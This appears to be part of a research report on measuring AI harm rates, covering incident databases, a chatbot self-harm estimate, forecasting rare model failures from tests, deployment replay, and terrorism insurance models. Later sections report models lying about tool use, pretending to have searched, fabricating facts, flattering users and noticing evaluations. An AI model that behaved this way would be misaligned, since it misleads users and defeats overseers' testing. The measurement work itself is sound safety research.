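Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, quote the OECD's definitions. An incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm to people's health, infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. These definitions cover a fatal collision, a libellous chatbot and a biased hiring program. That breadth suits a library of cases, but it is little help to an engineer who wants a failure rate, because a single rate would combine very different kinds of failure.

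Incidents are hard to count even with an agreed definition. An AIID entry may describe one victim or hundreds. The OECD's software groups articles only within a four-day window, so a lawsuit filed months after a death can appear as a second incident. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) merged both databases with a third, removed duplicates and dropped reports in which nobody was harmed. This left 9,001 incidents since 2016, fewer than the OECD monitor alone had listed some months earlier.

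Many events never reach an incident database, because somebody has to notice the harm, realise that an AI system was involved, record it and tell someone who will publish it. Mengesha and colleagues think this process works best for sudden, dramatic harm to an English-speaking consumer. It works badly for something like a credit-scoring program that marks down everyone in certain postcodes, because each victim sees only a rejected application. The companies that provide or run AI systems are best placed to notice harm, but Allmendinger and colleagues found that they had disclosed fewer than 2% of incidents.

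### Testing the news against the collision reports

California requires driverless-car companies to report every collision, so researchers can check how well news stories track the real number. Abraham and colleagues compared the AIID's monthly count of driverless-car incidents with the state's collision reports over what they give as 85 months. The AIID recorded 0 to 4 incidents a month, while California recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two was 0.123, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Reporting delays don't explain the low correlation. When the researchers shifted one series by up to six months in either direction, the correlation never rose above 0.199 and was never statistically significant.

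Abraham and colleagues then tried a coarser test. Epidemiologists often can't say exactly how many people have a disease, but they can say whether it is spreading, stable or declining. The team defined six such phases for AI harms, from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to "rare and mitigated". They assigned a phase to each month based on how high the count was and whether it was rising, once using the AIID and once using the California reports. The two sources gave the same phase in 15.3% of months, compared with the 9.7% expected by chance.

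The test was harsher than it needed to be. The AIID had no incidents in 46 of the months, which put them in the "no evidenced occurrence" phase. California had collisions every month, so none of those 46 could have matched. In the other 39 months the phases agreed 13 times, which is still poor but better than the 8 or so expected by chance. The AIID series also included other states and Tesla cars under human supervision, so the two series did not cover quite the same events. And the dates that Abraham and colleagues give, January 2019 to February 2025, span 74 months, so either the dates or the figure of 85 must be wrong. Even allowing for these problems, the AIID is probably not a good source of rates. It misses most collisions in the best-documented area of AI, so it is unlikely to do better where nobody has to report anything.

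Reading the news stories may reveal more than counting them with a program. Abraham and colleagues set the Tesla cases aside and looked for changes in who was operating in California. They argue that Cruise's arrival in June 2022 and its departure after an accident in October 2023 mark the start and end of the period of greatest risk. The nearest breaks their software found in the collision reports were in December 2021 and August 2023. The dates match reasonably well, but the researchers read the stories themselves, and they already knew the industry's history and had the collision data. A fairer test would use readers who didn't know the history or have the collision data.

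Even with good data, the record is too short to support many firm conclusions. AIID incidents per million miles appeared to decline between late 2020 and late 2024, and Abraham and colleagues take this as a sign that growth in driving accounts for the number of incidents. But the p-value is 0.27, so the decline could easily be noise.

### Separating harm from exposure

Outside driving, it is often unclear what counts as exposure. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, gives the example of a hospital, where the number of injured patients could be divided by the number of AI outputs, the number of decisions in which a doctor saw an AI recommendation, or the number of patients whose care involved AI. A single stay can generate hundreds of outputs, so the rate per output might be hundreds of times lower than the rate per patient for the same injuries. Most hospital records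 do not mark which decisions AI informed, so only the crudest of these rates can be calculated.

Researchers sometimes use a proxy for exposure. For deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video, Abraham and colleagues estimated exposure from the number of "stars" that users of the website GitHub gave to eight popular programs. After adjusting for this and for media attention, they found that the risk jumped in March 2022 and stayed high for 43 months. The result held under various changes to the statistical settings. Stars are an imperfect proxy, though, because they measure how many programmers like a tool, and a fraudster can make any number of fakes with one program.

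Mengesha and colleagues take a more systematic approach, starting with a narrow question that names the people or systems at risk, the situation that exposes them, the harmful event and the period. They then estimate harm and exposure separately for two periods and compare how fast each grew. When exposure is growing, they call the risk "escalating" if harm is growing faster and "mitigating" if harm per exposure is falling, even if more people are getting hurt.

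Each estimate also has a tier. The top tier is direct measurement from an authoritative source, such as crash filings. The second tier combines several partial sources, and the third is a range that experts consider plausible. When the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, or the experts can't agree on one, Mengesha and colleagues abstain and call the question unclassifiable.

Plant analysts have been less strict. In the ASSURANCE exercise, teams went ahead with estimates for one pipe that differed by a factor of 20,000, where this rule would have required them to stop and work out why. For AI, the rule also helps regulators, since one who sees "unclassifiable" at least knows which data to ask for. Mengesha and colleagues had to abstain on AI-assisted cyberattacks against large financial firms and on deepfake scams, because attackers do not disclose how often they try and victims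 seldom report failed attempts.

### A worked case: chatbots and self-harm

In their main example, Mengesha and colleagues ask how many times a year someone in the United States talks to a chatbot about suicide or self-harm and the chatbot encourages them or fails to discourage them.

The databases were little help. A language model that searched the AI Incident Database (AIID) found 2 matching incidents in 2024 and 12 in 2025. The estimated harm in the 2025 entries was between 10,014 and 110,025 conversations, almost all from two articles about chatbots in general. After the researchers removed duplicates and general articles, the OECD monitor had one individual case in 2024 and three in 2025, which they counted as four instances of harm.

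So the researchers built an estimate from other sources. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had reported that in October 2025 about 0.15% of its users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The researchers estimated from usage statistics that the number of Americans who used any chatbot weekly had grown from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025, and they applied the 0.15% rate to all of these users. OpenAI had also tested how often its models gave undesirable replies in such conversations. The researchers used the results to estimate that about 60% of replies were undesirable until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

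| | 2024 | 2025 | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | 3 |
| Those with an undesirable reply | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 |
| Share with an undesirable reply | 60% | 33% | 0.55 |

The number of bad replies rose by two-thirds while the chance of getting one nearly halved. To allow for error, the researchers ran a simulation in which each harm estimate could be off by a factor of 2 and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. The resulting weights were 59% for "mitigating", 10% for "escalating" and 32% for "unclassifiable". These weights depend on the error factors, which the researchers chose by rough judgement.

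The totals are probably too high. OpenAI measured its models on "challenging" conversations, and ordinary ones are presumably easier to handle well. The researchers also assumed that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT, which is doubtful for the companion apps involved in several lawsuits over teenagers' deaths. The trend is more believable than the totals, because an error that is the same in both years cancels out. But all the evidence for the improvement comes from one company's tests of its own models.

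The case also shows how much a count of bad replies differs from a count of deaths. The 2025 figures are three individual cases from the OECD monitor and an estimated four million conversations with a bad reply. Nobody knows how many of those conversations led to an injury, or how many of the people would have been harmed anyway.

### Catastrophes and superseded models

The harms that worry governments most, such as an AI-assisted epidemic, have not happened, but so short a record is weak evidence about how likely they are. If such catastrophes occurred at random, once every ten years on average, the chance of seeing none in the four years since ChatGPT's launch would be 67%. If they occurred once every fifty years, it would be 92%. Someone who began by thinking the two rates equally likely should now favour the lower one by only about 1.4 to 1.

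HSE's analysts learned much more from finding no catastrophic failures among LPG tanks, since their record covered 280,000 vessel-years and any of those tanks could have burst. It is tempting to say that chatbots have an even longer record, of many billions of conversations. But a request for a recipe is not a trial in which an epidemic could have started. The relevant exposure is the number of times that someone with the motive and the means tried to do great harm with a sufficiently capable model, and nobody has that number. (What developers can prove by running many tests without a failure is a separate matter, since they at least know how many tests they ran.)

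The data also goes out of date, and most of the four years were spent with weaker models. In the chatbot case, the estimated share of bad replies fell from 60% in July 2025 to 8% in October because OpenAI released a new model and then updated it. A rate calculated from the first half of the year would have been more than seven times too high by autumn. Updates can also make a model worse. Ezell and colleagues recall that an April 2025 update made one of OpenAI's models excessively flattering, and the company concluded that several changes that had each looked beneficial separately may have combined to cause it.

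Waymo has changed its software and vehicles too, but its cars do the same task after an update, and a crash is still the same kind of event. When a new language model can do things its predecessor couldn't, it can also fail in ways that don't appear in the old record.

### What near misses and reporting laws could add

Advocates of better incident reporting point out that aviation became safe largely because airlines and regulators studied accidents and near misses, long before they had enough crashes to calculate a precise rate for each cause. Mengesha and colleagues add that measuring a trend requires less accurate data than measuring an absolute rate, because a steady bias equally affects the periods being compared. That argument holds only if the bias is steady, and NHTSA may have changed the bias when it changed its reporting threshold in 2025.

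Near misses are more common than disasters, but an analyst needs to know the ratio between them to estimate one from the other. Human drivers have about 18 injury crashes for every serious one. At that ratio, Waymo's 183 injury crashes would have included about 10 serious ones, but there were 3. The human ratio overestimated Waymo's serious crashes, and it could as easily underestimate another system's. Near misses are more useful for finding causes. Ezell and colleagues argue that investigators of AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, need activity logs, system documentation and details of the tools the agent used. Public databases rarely contain any of these.

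Companies have reasons to keep information about AI harms to themselves. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, explains that a written record of harms can become evidence in a lawsuit. Many companies instead collect complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes without using the word "harm". McGregor suggests that governments begin with security incidents, for which they already have reporting systems and face less political resistance.

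The reporting laws passed so far are narrow. Mengesha and colleagues summarise them as they stood in May 2026:

| Law | Who reports | What they report | Who sees it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | Companies behind "high-risk" systems and general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Serious incidents | National authorities or the EU's AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | A handful of frontier developers | Catastrophic harm, security breaches, loss of control | The state, with no duty to publish |
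| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | A handful of frontier developers | Much the same as in California | The state, with no duty to publish |

These laws should give regulators a more complete list of the worst events, and investigating even one could reveal a cause that applies to many systems. But the laws will not produce many failure rates. The EU's definition of a serious incident leaves out much ordinary harm, and no one is responsible for combining the reports that different authorities receive. In California and New York, the reporting threshold is so high that there might be very few reports in a normal year.

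Santoro complains that none of the current reporting efforts has solved the problem of exposure. Developers could help fairly easily by estimating how often users have particular kinds of conversation, as OpenAI did with its 0.15% figure, and publishing the estimates for each version of a model. Regulators could then calculate rates for common harms while that version was still in use.

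## Estimating rare failures of a model from test results

Developers know how many tests they ran on a model and how many it failed, so they don't have to guess the exposure. But the failures people worry about most are too rare to turn up in a test of practical size. Engineers who certify software for aircraft and reactors met this problem decades ago, and two papers from 1993 explain how little we can conclude when a system passes every test.

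### Three million tests without a failure

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, as Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, explain. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives, for large *n*,

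p ≈ 3/n

Three million trials without a failure therefore support an upper bound of one in a million on the failure rate. At that rate, a system would fail about 1,000 times in a billion uses. The true rate might be much lower, but three million trials are too few to establish that.

HSE's analysts used the same reasoning for LPG tanks but accepted 50% confidence. From 280,000 vessel-years without a catastrophic failure, they derived an upper bound of 2.5 failures per million vessel-years. At 95% confidence, the bound would have been about 11 per million.

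Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, considered a flight system that must fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour missions. At that rate, a single copy would run for an average of 1.1 million years before its first failure, and 10,000 copies running together would take 114 years. Testing is more practical when a system receives inputs rarely but engineers can test each one quickly. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, engineers can test 1.1 million years' worth of inputs in 16 days. Developers of language models can also test quickly, on many copies at once, but people send these models billions of prompts a day, so three million trials amount to a few minutes of use.

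Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, ask how long a system that has not yet failed will go on working. If the analyst starts with no opinion about the failure rate, and the system has run for a time t₀ without failing, its chance of surviving a further time t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

So it has an even chance of lasting as long again. By the same formula, a model with three million clean trials has a 0.3% chance of completing the next billion without a failure. An analyst with other reasons to expect a low failure rate will be more optimistic, but most of that confidence comes from those reasons. In one of their examples, the analyst wants to conclude that the median time to the first failure is a million hours, but can test for only a thousand. The tests add so little evidence that the analyst essentially has to believe the million-hour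 figure before testing.

Engineers can often test physical equipment under more stress than it will meet in use. If a vessel holds well above its working pressure, they can infer that it will hold at lower pressures. Littlewood and Strigini point out that this doesn't work for software, which fails on particular combinations of inputs and not under too much of some identifiable stress. Repairing software can also introduce a new fault, and the only way to rule that out by testing is another long run without failures. A developer who retrains a model after finding a failure has much the same problem.

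### Forecasting from near misses

A pass-or-fail record discards information. A model that refuses a dangerous request might have complied one time in a thousand or one time in a billion, and the first case is much closer to a failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this difference to forecast failures that did not occur in the tests. Most of them work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Their method has five steps:

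1. Draw a set of test prompts, usually 100 to 1,000, from the same source as the prompts the model will meet in use.
2. For each prompt, estimate *p*, the probability that a single reply shows the unwanted behaviour. The analyst can sample many replies and count, or can compute the probability that the model gives to one particular harmful sentence, which is much cheaper.
3. Convert each *p* into a score, ψ = −log(−log p). Riskier prompts have higher scores.
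4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, where S is the share of prompts that score above ψ.
5. Extend the line to S = 1/n. The score there, −(log n + b)/a, is the forecast for the riskiest of *n* prompts, and the analyst converts it back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima such as record floods. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, in which log S is close to a straight line for high scores. They justify this choice partly by analogy with how models improve during training, so a better test of it is whether the forecasts come true.

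In practice, the straight line means that the exponent of *p* shrinks by the same proportion with every tenfold increase in prompts. In this invented example it shrinks by a quarter each time:

| Number of prompts | Chance of a bad reply to the riskiest one | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1 in 100 million | Tests |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | Tests |
| 10,000 | 1 in 32,000 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 2,400 | Forecast |

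A developer who had tried each of the 1,000 test prompts once would almost certainly have seen no failures. The analyst can also use the forecast to estimate the chance of at least one bad reply across all *n* prompts, which is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). This chance can be high even when no single prompt is very likely to produce a bad reply.

### How accurate the forecasts were

For their main experiment, Jones and colleagues chose 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and had a model write 100,000 prompts about each. They tested two Claude models and the corresponding base models, measuring a prompt's risk as the probability that the tested model would respond with one specific harmful sentence. From test sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast the risk of the riskiest prompt among 10,000 to 90,000.

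The Gumbel forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was off by a factor of about 250. Of the Gumbel forecasts, 72% were within a factor of ten of the truth, so the rest must have missed by a factor of well over 100 on average. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous error because it gives a developer false confidence.

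Other forecasts were more accurate. The researchers' estimates of how often prompts would exceed a set danger level were typically off by a factor of about six. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled whole replies and checked them for a key piece of information. The forecast for the riskiest prompt was off by a factor of 1.5, but the probabilities in that experiment were often large, which left less room for error.

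They also wrote 100,000 system prompts, which are instructions that prepare a model for a particular job, and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. When no system prompt in the test set made the bad answer the more likely one, the forecast of that answer's highest probability was off by 0.14 on average. The researchers acknowledge that a model may act differently from how it answers such questions.

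The forecasts covered at most about a thousand times as many prompts as the tests. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of prompts, since that takes only a slightly longer line on a logarithmic plot. I am less confident, because the ten highest scores among 1,000 prompts span only one factor of ten in rarity, and a forecast for a billion prompts extends the line by six more factors of ten.

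The line may also bend. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) tested the method on real user prompts marked as toxic in a public dataset, and measured the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the riskiest prompt was too low for all eleven models.

They trace such errors to the assumptions that the tail is straight as far out as the forecast goes and that the test set includes the kinds of prompt that cause the worst failures. Suppose one prompt in a hundred million makes a model comply with a request it should refuse. A test of a million prompts would probably contain none of them, while ten billion uses would contain about a hundred. If ordinary prompts reveal little about how the model handles the rare kind, no method of extrapolation can help.

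Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose training the model until its worst failures fall on the line. In two artificial settings, a password game and a grid with hidden traps, this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60. However, a developer would still need training data that contain the rare kinds of prompt or similar ones.

### Making rare failures easier to find

Another approach is to search for inputs that cause the failure, then correct the estimate for the bias the search introduces. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, defined the problem for small models as estimating the probability of an output too rare to find by random sampling, given a precise description of the inputs. They compared importance sampling, which searches for inputs that produce the output and gives less weight to those the search made more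 likely to be selected, with extrapolation from the model's internal activity. Importance sampling worked better, and both did better than random sampling.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) apply importance sampling to a model's replies to a single prompt. They alter the model's internal activity to make it less likely to refuse, then sample from this unsafe version. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times more likely than the original to give a particular harmful reply, that reply counts as a thousandth of a failure. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than sampling the original model repeatedly, and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

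Their results also show that testing only one reply per prompt can be misleading. When asked each of 313 harmful questions once, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. After 10,000 samples per question, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74%. Harmless-looking changes of wording also mattered, and for one question, rephrasing raised another model's chance of a harmful answer from about 1 in a million to 19%.

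Angell and colleagues forecast the riskiest of a new set of prompts quite accurately, but the test was easy because the new set was only a little over twice as large as the old one and both contained rewordings of the same questions. The method also requires access to the model's internals and relies on another model to label harmful replies.

The estimates become less reliable at lower probabilities. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) studied outputs with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, in models with one to four layers. Searches for inputs that produce these outputs often found none and gave an estimate of zero, while the main alternative tended to estimate too high. The best method depends on whether the analyst considers a false alarm or a missed danger worse.

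Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, use only a model's replies, so they could test commercial models, including GPT-5.4. They break a rare event into a series of more common ones. If a tenth of prompts pass a first level of severity, a tenth of those pass a second, and so on, the probability of passing the fourth level is 1 in 10,000. Using as few as 200 replies, they estimated how often a model's reply would be extremely long. But they generate their prompts mathematically from another model's vocabulary, and they warn that the results do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

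### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI makes tests resemble use more directly. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take past ChatGPT conversations, remove identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message and have the new model write the next reply. Another model then checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the researchers apply the same checks to real conversations to find out whether the forecast was right, which the teams in ASSURANCE never had the opportunity to do.

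The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies. The researchers finalized these forecasts after the model's release but before they looked at the outcomes.

| Behaviour | Previous model, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
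| "Calculator hacking" | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five. The largest error was for calculator hacking, which means using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to have searched for something. That forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

Overall, the replay was no more accurate than assuming that the new model would behave exactly like the old one. But where a rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay was more accurate in 8 of 11 cases. This is useful because a developer mainly needs warning of such changes, though 11 cases is a small sample.

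OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) presents the method as an addition to the company's other safety tests. Replay cannot replace a search for rare disasters, because a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a replay of one million. Outside auditors also lack access to the private conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) discusses public chat records as a substitute. When Williams and colleagues used conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, which is surprisingly good for such old data.

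### When use no longer resembles the tests

All these estimates assume that test prompts resemble real ones. The equivalent assumption holds for a driverless car tested on the same public roads where it will be used, but a chatbot's users can suddenly change what they ask.

For ordinary use over a few months, the assumption seems to hold fairly well. Williams and colleagues found that their largest errors came from differences between the replay software and the real product. With a perfect replay, changes in users' conversations would have put the estimates off by a factor of at most about 2.5. But GPT-5.4 differed only modestly from its predecessor, and the researchers do not claim the same for a model with very different abilities or tools. Their sample also left out business customers, API use, conversations with attached files and users who had not agreed to share their data, so it may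 well have missed people planning crimes.

Adversaries are a harder problem because they look for prompts that work. In the invented example above, the riskiest of 100,000 prompts had a 1 in 2,400 chance of success. A random user would hardly ever send that prompt, but an attacker who found it could send it 2,400 times, with a 63% chance of at least one success, and then share the prompt with others. Jones and colleagues studied only attackers who do not adapt. Their forecast of the riskiest prompt is still useful here because it suggests what a persistent attacker might find, which the average failure rate across users does not.

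### Models that recognise tests

Language models can sometimes tell when they are being tested, a problem the 1993 papers did not have to consider for flight software. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, the results don't represent its behaviour in use, and running more tests only narrows the error bars around the wrong failure rate. Even three million trials without a failure would support the 3/n bound only for situations the model takes to be tests.

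Williams and colleagues measured how recognisable the tests are by showing GPT-5.2 complete records of its own work and asking whether each came from a test:

| Source of the record | Share classified as a test |
| --- | --- |
| Conventional tests | 99–100% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% |
| Real conversations | 5.4% |

Recognising a test when asked is different from thinking about it unprompted. In 27% of tests for scheming, the model wrote in its reasoning that it was being evaluated, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. These figures cover only what the model writes down, and the researchers caution that future models may reveal less of their reasoning.

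Replay is harder when a model acts as an agent, because rerunning its commands would change files and send messages, so the researchers had another model imitate the tools' responses. At first, a model asked to pick the real record from a pair chose the imitation only 11.6% of the time. After the researchers gave the imitating model the original code and examples of past responses, among other things, this rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give. A more capable model might still notice differences that this one missed.

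### A frequency of outputs

Even a perfect estimate from these methods would only show how often a model produces certain outputs. Jones and colleagues count a reply as a failure if it contains a particular fact about a dangerous substance. They do not estimate whether the reader already knew the fact, could obtain the materials or would go on to hurt anyone. Their estimate corresponds to the frequency of a leak in the plant calculation, before the analyst considers the wind, the distance to the nearest house or the dose. Estimating harm from an AI model's capability requires a separate model of how people use that capability, as in the attempts to estimate losses from AI-assisted cyberattacks.

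The gap is smaller when the output itself does the damage, as when an agent deletes someone's files or a chatbot falsely reports that it has finished a job. Severity still matters, though. GPT-5.4 fabricated facts in about 0.3% of replies, but a wrong date in a pub quiz counts as much toward that figure as a wrong dose of medicine.

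## Terrorism models: attack frequencies set by experts

Someone who uses an AI model to do deliberate harm can change target and method if the first plan looks likely to fail. Insurers had to price a similar risk after the attacks of September 11, 2001. RMS, a company that models disasters for insurers, put their losses from those attacks at more than $40 billion in its paper *Quantifying U.S. Terrorism Risk*. Engineers could already calculate what a bomb does to a building, but large attacks on American cities had been too rare to give insurers a usable frequency. Terrorists also respond to defences, whereas storms don't change course when someone builds a seawall, as John Major of the insurance broker Guy Carpenter put it in Insurance Journal (2002).

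### The parts of a catastrophe model

Catastrophe models are programs that simulate many possible disasters to estimate the distribution of yearly losses. Insurers already used them for hurricanes and earthquakes when RMS released one for terrorism in September 2002. A competitor, AIR Worldwide, had its own by January 2003. *Assessing the Nature and Role of Terrorism Risk Models* (Mitchell and Silke, 2023) compares these two models with Sunstone, which belongs to Mitchell's employer, Guy Carpenter.

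Each model starts with a catalogue of attacks, which pairs possible targets with weapons. RMS's catalogue has more than 90,000 attacks, from 600-pound car bombs to nuclear explosions. For each attack, a hazard module calculates how far the blast, gas or radiation reaches, and a damage module converts this into repair costs, lost business and injuries. The insurer supplies the locations and values of everything it covers. A financial module then applies deductibles and policy limits to find the insurer's share of the loss.

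The remaining input is the yearly frequency of each attack. With it, the insurer can calculate an average yearly loss, by multiplying each loss by its frequency and adding up the results. It can also draw an exceedance curve, which resembles a chemical plant's F-N curve but shows the yearly probability of losing at least a given amount of money. Here is an invented example with three possible attacks:

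| Attack | Frequency | Loss | Contribution to average yearly loss | Yearly chance of at least this loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Car bomb | 1 in 100 years | $50 million | $0.5 million | 1.21% |
| Truck bomb | 1 in 500 years | $500 million | $1 million | 0.21% |
| Chemical attack | 1 in 10,000 years | $5 billion | $0.5 million | 0.01% |

The average yearly loss is $2 million. Insurers also look at the "100-year loss", the amount that losses have a 1% chance of reaching in any year. Here it is $50 million, and the 1,000-year loss is $500 million.

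If the true frequencies are half of what the experts estimated, the average yearly loss falls to $1 million. The 100-year loss falls to zero, because the chance of any attack in a year is only 0.6%. But the 1,000-year loss is still $500 million. The same error in frequency can therefore matter a great deal or not at all, depending on which figure the insurer uses.

### Blasts, plumes and the choice of weapon

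The damage calculation resembles the one for a chemical plant. Sunstone's designers draw rings around a bomb, with total loss at the centre and a 1% loss at the edge. RMS and AIR also account for each building's construction, height and use. For chemical and biological weapons, RMS simulates releases of several sizes, indoors and outdoors, in different winds. RMS estimates that a kilogram of anthrax slurry released in Philadelphia would kill 10,000 people and cost insurers $44 billion, and that 75 kilograms would kill 60,000 and cost $216 billion.

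Unlike a tank of ammonia, a terrorist's weapon has no fixed maximum size, so the modellers have to choose one. Their choices differ a good deal:

| | RMS | AIR | Sunstone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Targets | About 7,000 | About 300,000 | About 1.3 million |
| Area with attack probabilities | Major cities in 7 countries | United States | Worldwide |
| Smallest bomb | 272 kg | 226 kg | Under 25 kg |
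| Largest nuclear device | 5 kilotons | 50 kilotons | 10 kilotons |
| Shootings and truck rammings | No | No | Yes |

Mitchell and Silke find the sizes of the chemical, biological and nuclear attacks hard to justify. RMS and AIR leave out small bombs because these are unlikely to cause catastrophic property losses. They also leave out shootings and truck rammings, which have been common in Western countries in recent years. These omissions are reasonable for an insurer worried about bankruptcy, but they mean that most actual attacks cannot be used to test the two models.

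### How the modellers set the frequencies

RMS estimates how many large attacks terrorists will attempt in a year and what share of them the authorities will stop. Ulrich (2006), an RMS executive, told Congress in *Terrorism Threats and the Insurance Market* that the company bases these estimates on trends and expert opinion. RMS then divides the total among the attacks in its catalogue according to the relative likelihood of each weapon, city and type of target. It bases these likelihoods partly on past attacks elsewhere. Ulrich reported, for example, that about 45% of jihadist attacks with car bombs or worse had taken place in a country's political or economic capital. For weapons that terrorists had almost never used, RMS had to rely on supposition informed by expert opinion and a survey of jihadist websites.

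AIR uses the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates separately and receive anonymous feedback from the group (*Insurance Journal*, *New AIR Estimation Model Helps Insurers Price Terrorism Risk*, 2003). The experts, who come from bodies such as the FBI and CIA, break each type of plot into steps and estimate the resources, skill, time and chance of success for each. AIR turns the results into a catalogue of simulated attacks, in which famous "trophy targets" are more likely to be attacked (AIR Worldwide, 2016).

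Sunstone relies more on a formula. Its analysts weight past attacks from a public database by age, from 0.65 for an attack in the last five years down to 0.02 for one more than 25 years old. Two small bombings of police stations in the same region, one in 2018 and one in 1990, would together count as 0.67. The analysts use these weights to divide a region's expected attacks among combinations of weapon and target, and can then raise or lower each result by up to 20%.

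Such databases mostly record attacks that succeeded at least in part, so they contain little information about how many plots the police stopped. Ulrich asked Congress for this information, as totals for suspected plots that the government had kept secret.

RMS also uses game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, which Insurance Journal (2002) described as central to the company's first model. RMS assumes that terrorists try to cause as much loss as they can and follow the path of least resistance, a principle that its *Fifteen Years After 7/7* (2020) traces to the terrorism researcher Magnus Ranstorp. If a government fortifies one building, an attack on a less protected one becomes more likely.

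Larger plots are also easier to discover, because each member has friends and relatives who might notice something. Suppose each member has an independent 20% chance of giving the plot away (an invented figure). A plot with two members then stays secret 64% of the time, but one with ten members only 11%. So RMS has reason to expect spectacular attacks to be rare, even without data on them.

RMS argues that such principles structure its model as seismology and meteorology structure models of natural disasters. The comparison is generous. In *A Terrorism Risk Analyst's Perspective on TRIA* (2005), RMS risk expert Gordon Woo had earlier called quantitative terrorism risk assessment "nascent" next to those sciences. Scientists can check a dispersion model by releasing chlorine in a desert, but they can't run a trial to find out how a terrorist group reacts to a new security barrier.

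### What insurers and the government do with the results

Insurers protect themselves partly with rules that don't require an estimate of attack frequency. Ulrich gives the example of a company that limits its total cover within any 400-metre radius to $500 million. The company might also require that a two-ton truck bomb anywhere in the country would cost it no more than $100 million. It sets these limits first, then turns to the average yearly loss and the exceedance curve, which it can use to set prices and decide how much reinsurance to buy.

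Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA) of 2002, US insurers must offer terrorism cover, and in return the government pays much of the loss from very large attacks. Under the 2013 terms, an insurer first paid a deductible equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums. The government then paid 85% of the rest, within an overall limit of $100 billion. An insurer with $1 billion in premiums and $1 billion in claims would have paid $200 million plus 15% of the remaining $800 million, or $320 million. The Congressional Budget Office used RMS's model to compare ways of dividing the losses.

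RAND, an American research organisation, used the same model in a break-even analysis of security regulations, which calculates how much a regulation would have to reduce the risk to be worth its cost. If a rule costs $100 million a year and the modelled average loss is $1 billion a year, the rule has to prevent at least a tenth of the loss. If the true loss is only half as large, it has to prevent a fifth. Officials can then judge whether either reduction is plausible without having to believe the exact attack frequency.

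### Forecasts and events

The models met with scepticism from the start. Lyon's *Modelling the unthinkable* reports that when AIR put Washington in its highest risk tier in 2002, the city's chief insurance regulator complained that the data on human behaviour were insufficient.

In September 2005, Claims Journal's *RMS Model Reports Increased Risk of Extreme U.S. Terrorism Losses* reported that RMS's model showed a rising risk of such losses over the next five years. RMS was then arguing for the renewal of TRIA. No extreme loss occurred in those years, but this is only weak evidence against the forecast, because one would have been unlikely even if the risk had risen.

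In July 2012, RMS lowered its estimate of how many large attacks terrorists would plan in the US each year from four to three, which cut the modelled attack frequency and the average yearly loss by 19%, according to Guy Carpenter's *RMS Global Probabilistic Terrorism Model* (2014). RMS's *Managing the Changing Landscape of Terrorism Risk* (2014) announced lower attack frequencies for Canada and four European countries after a review of a decade of plots.

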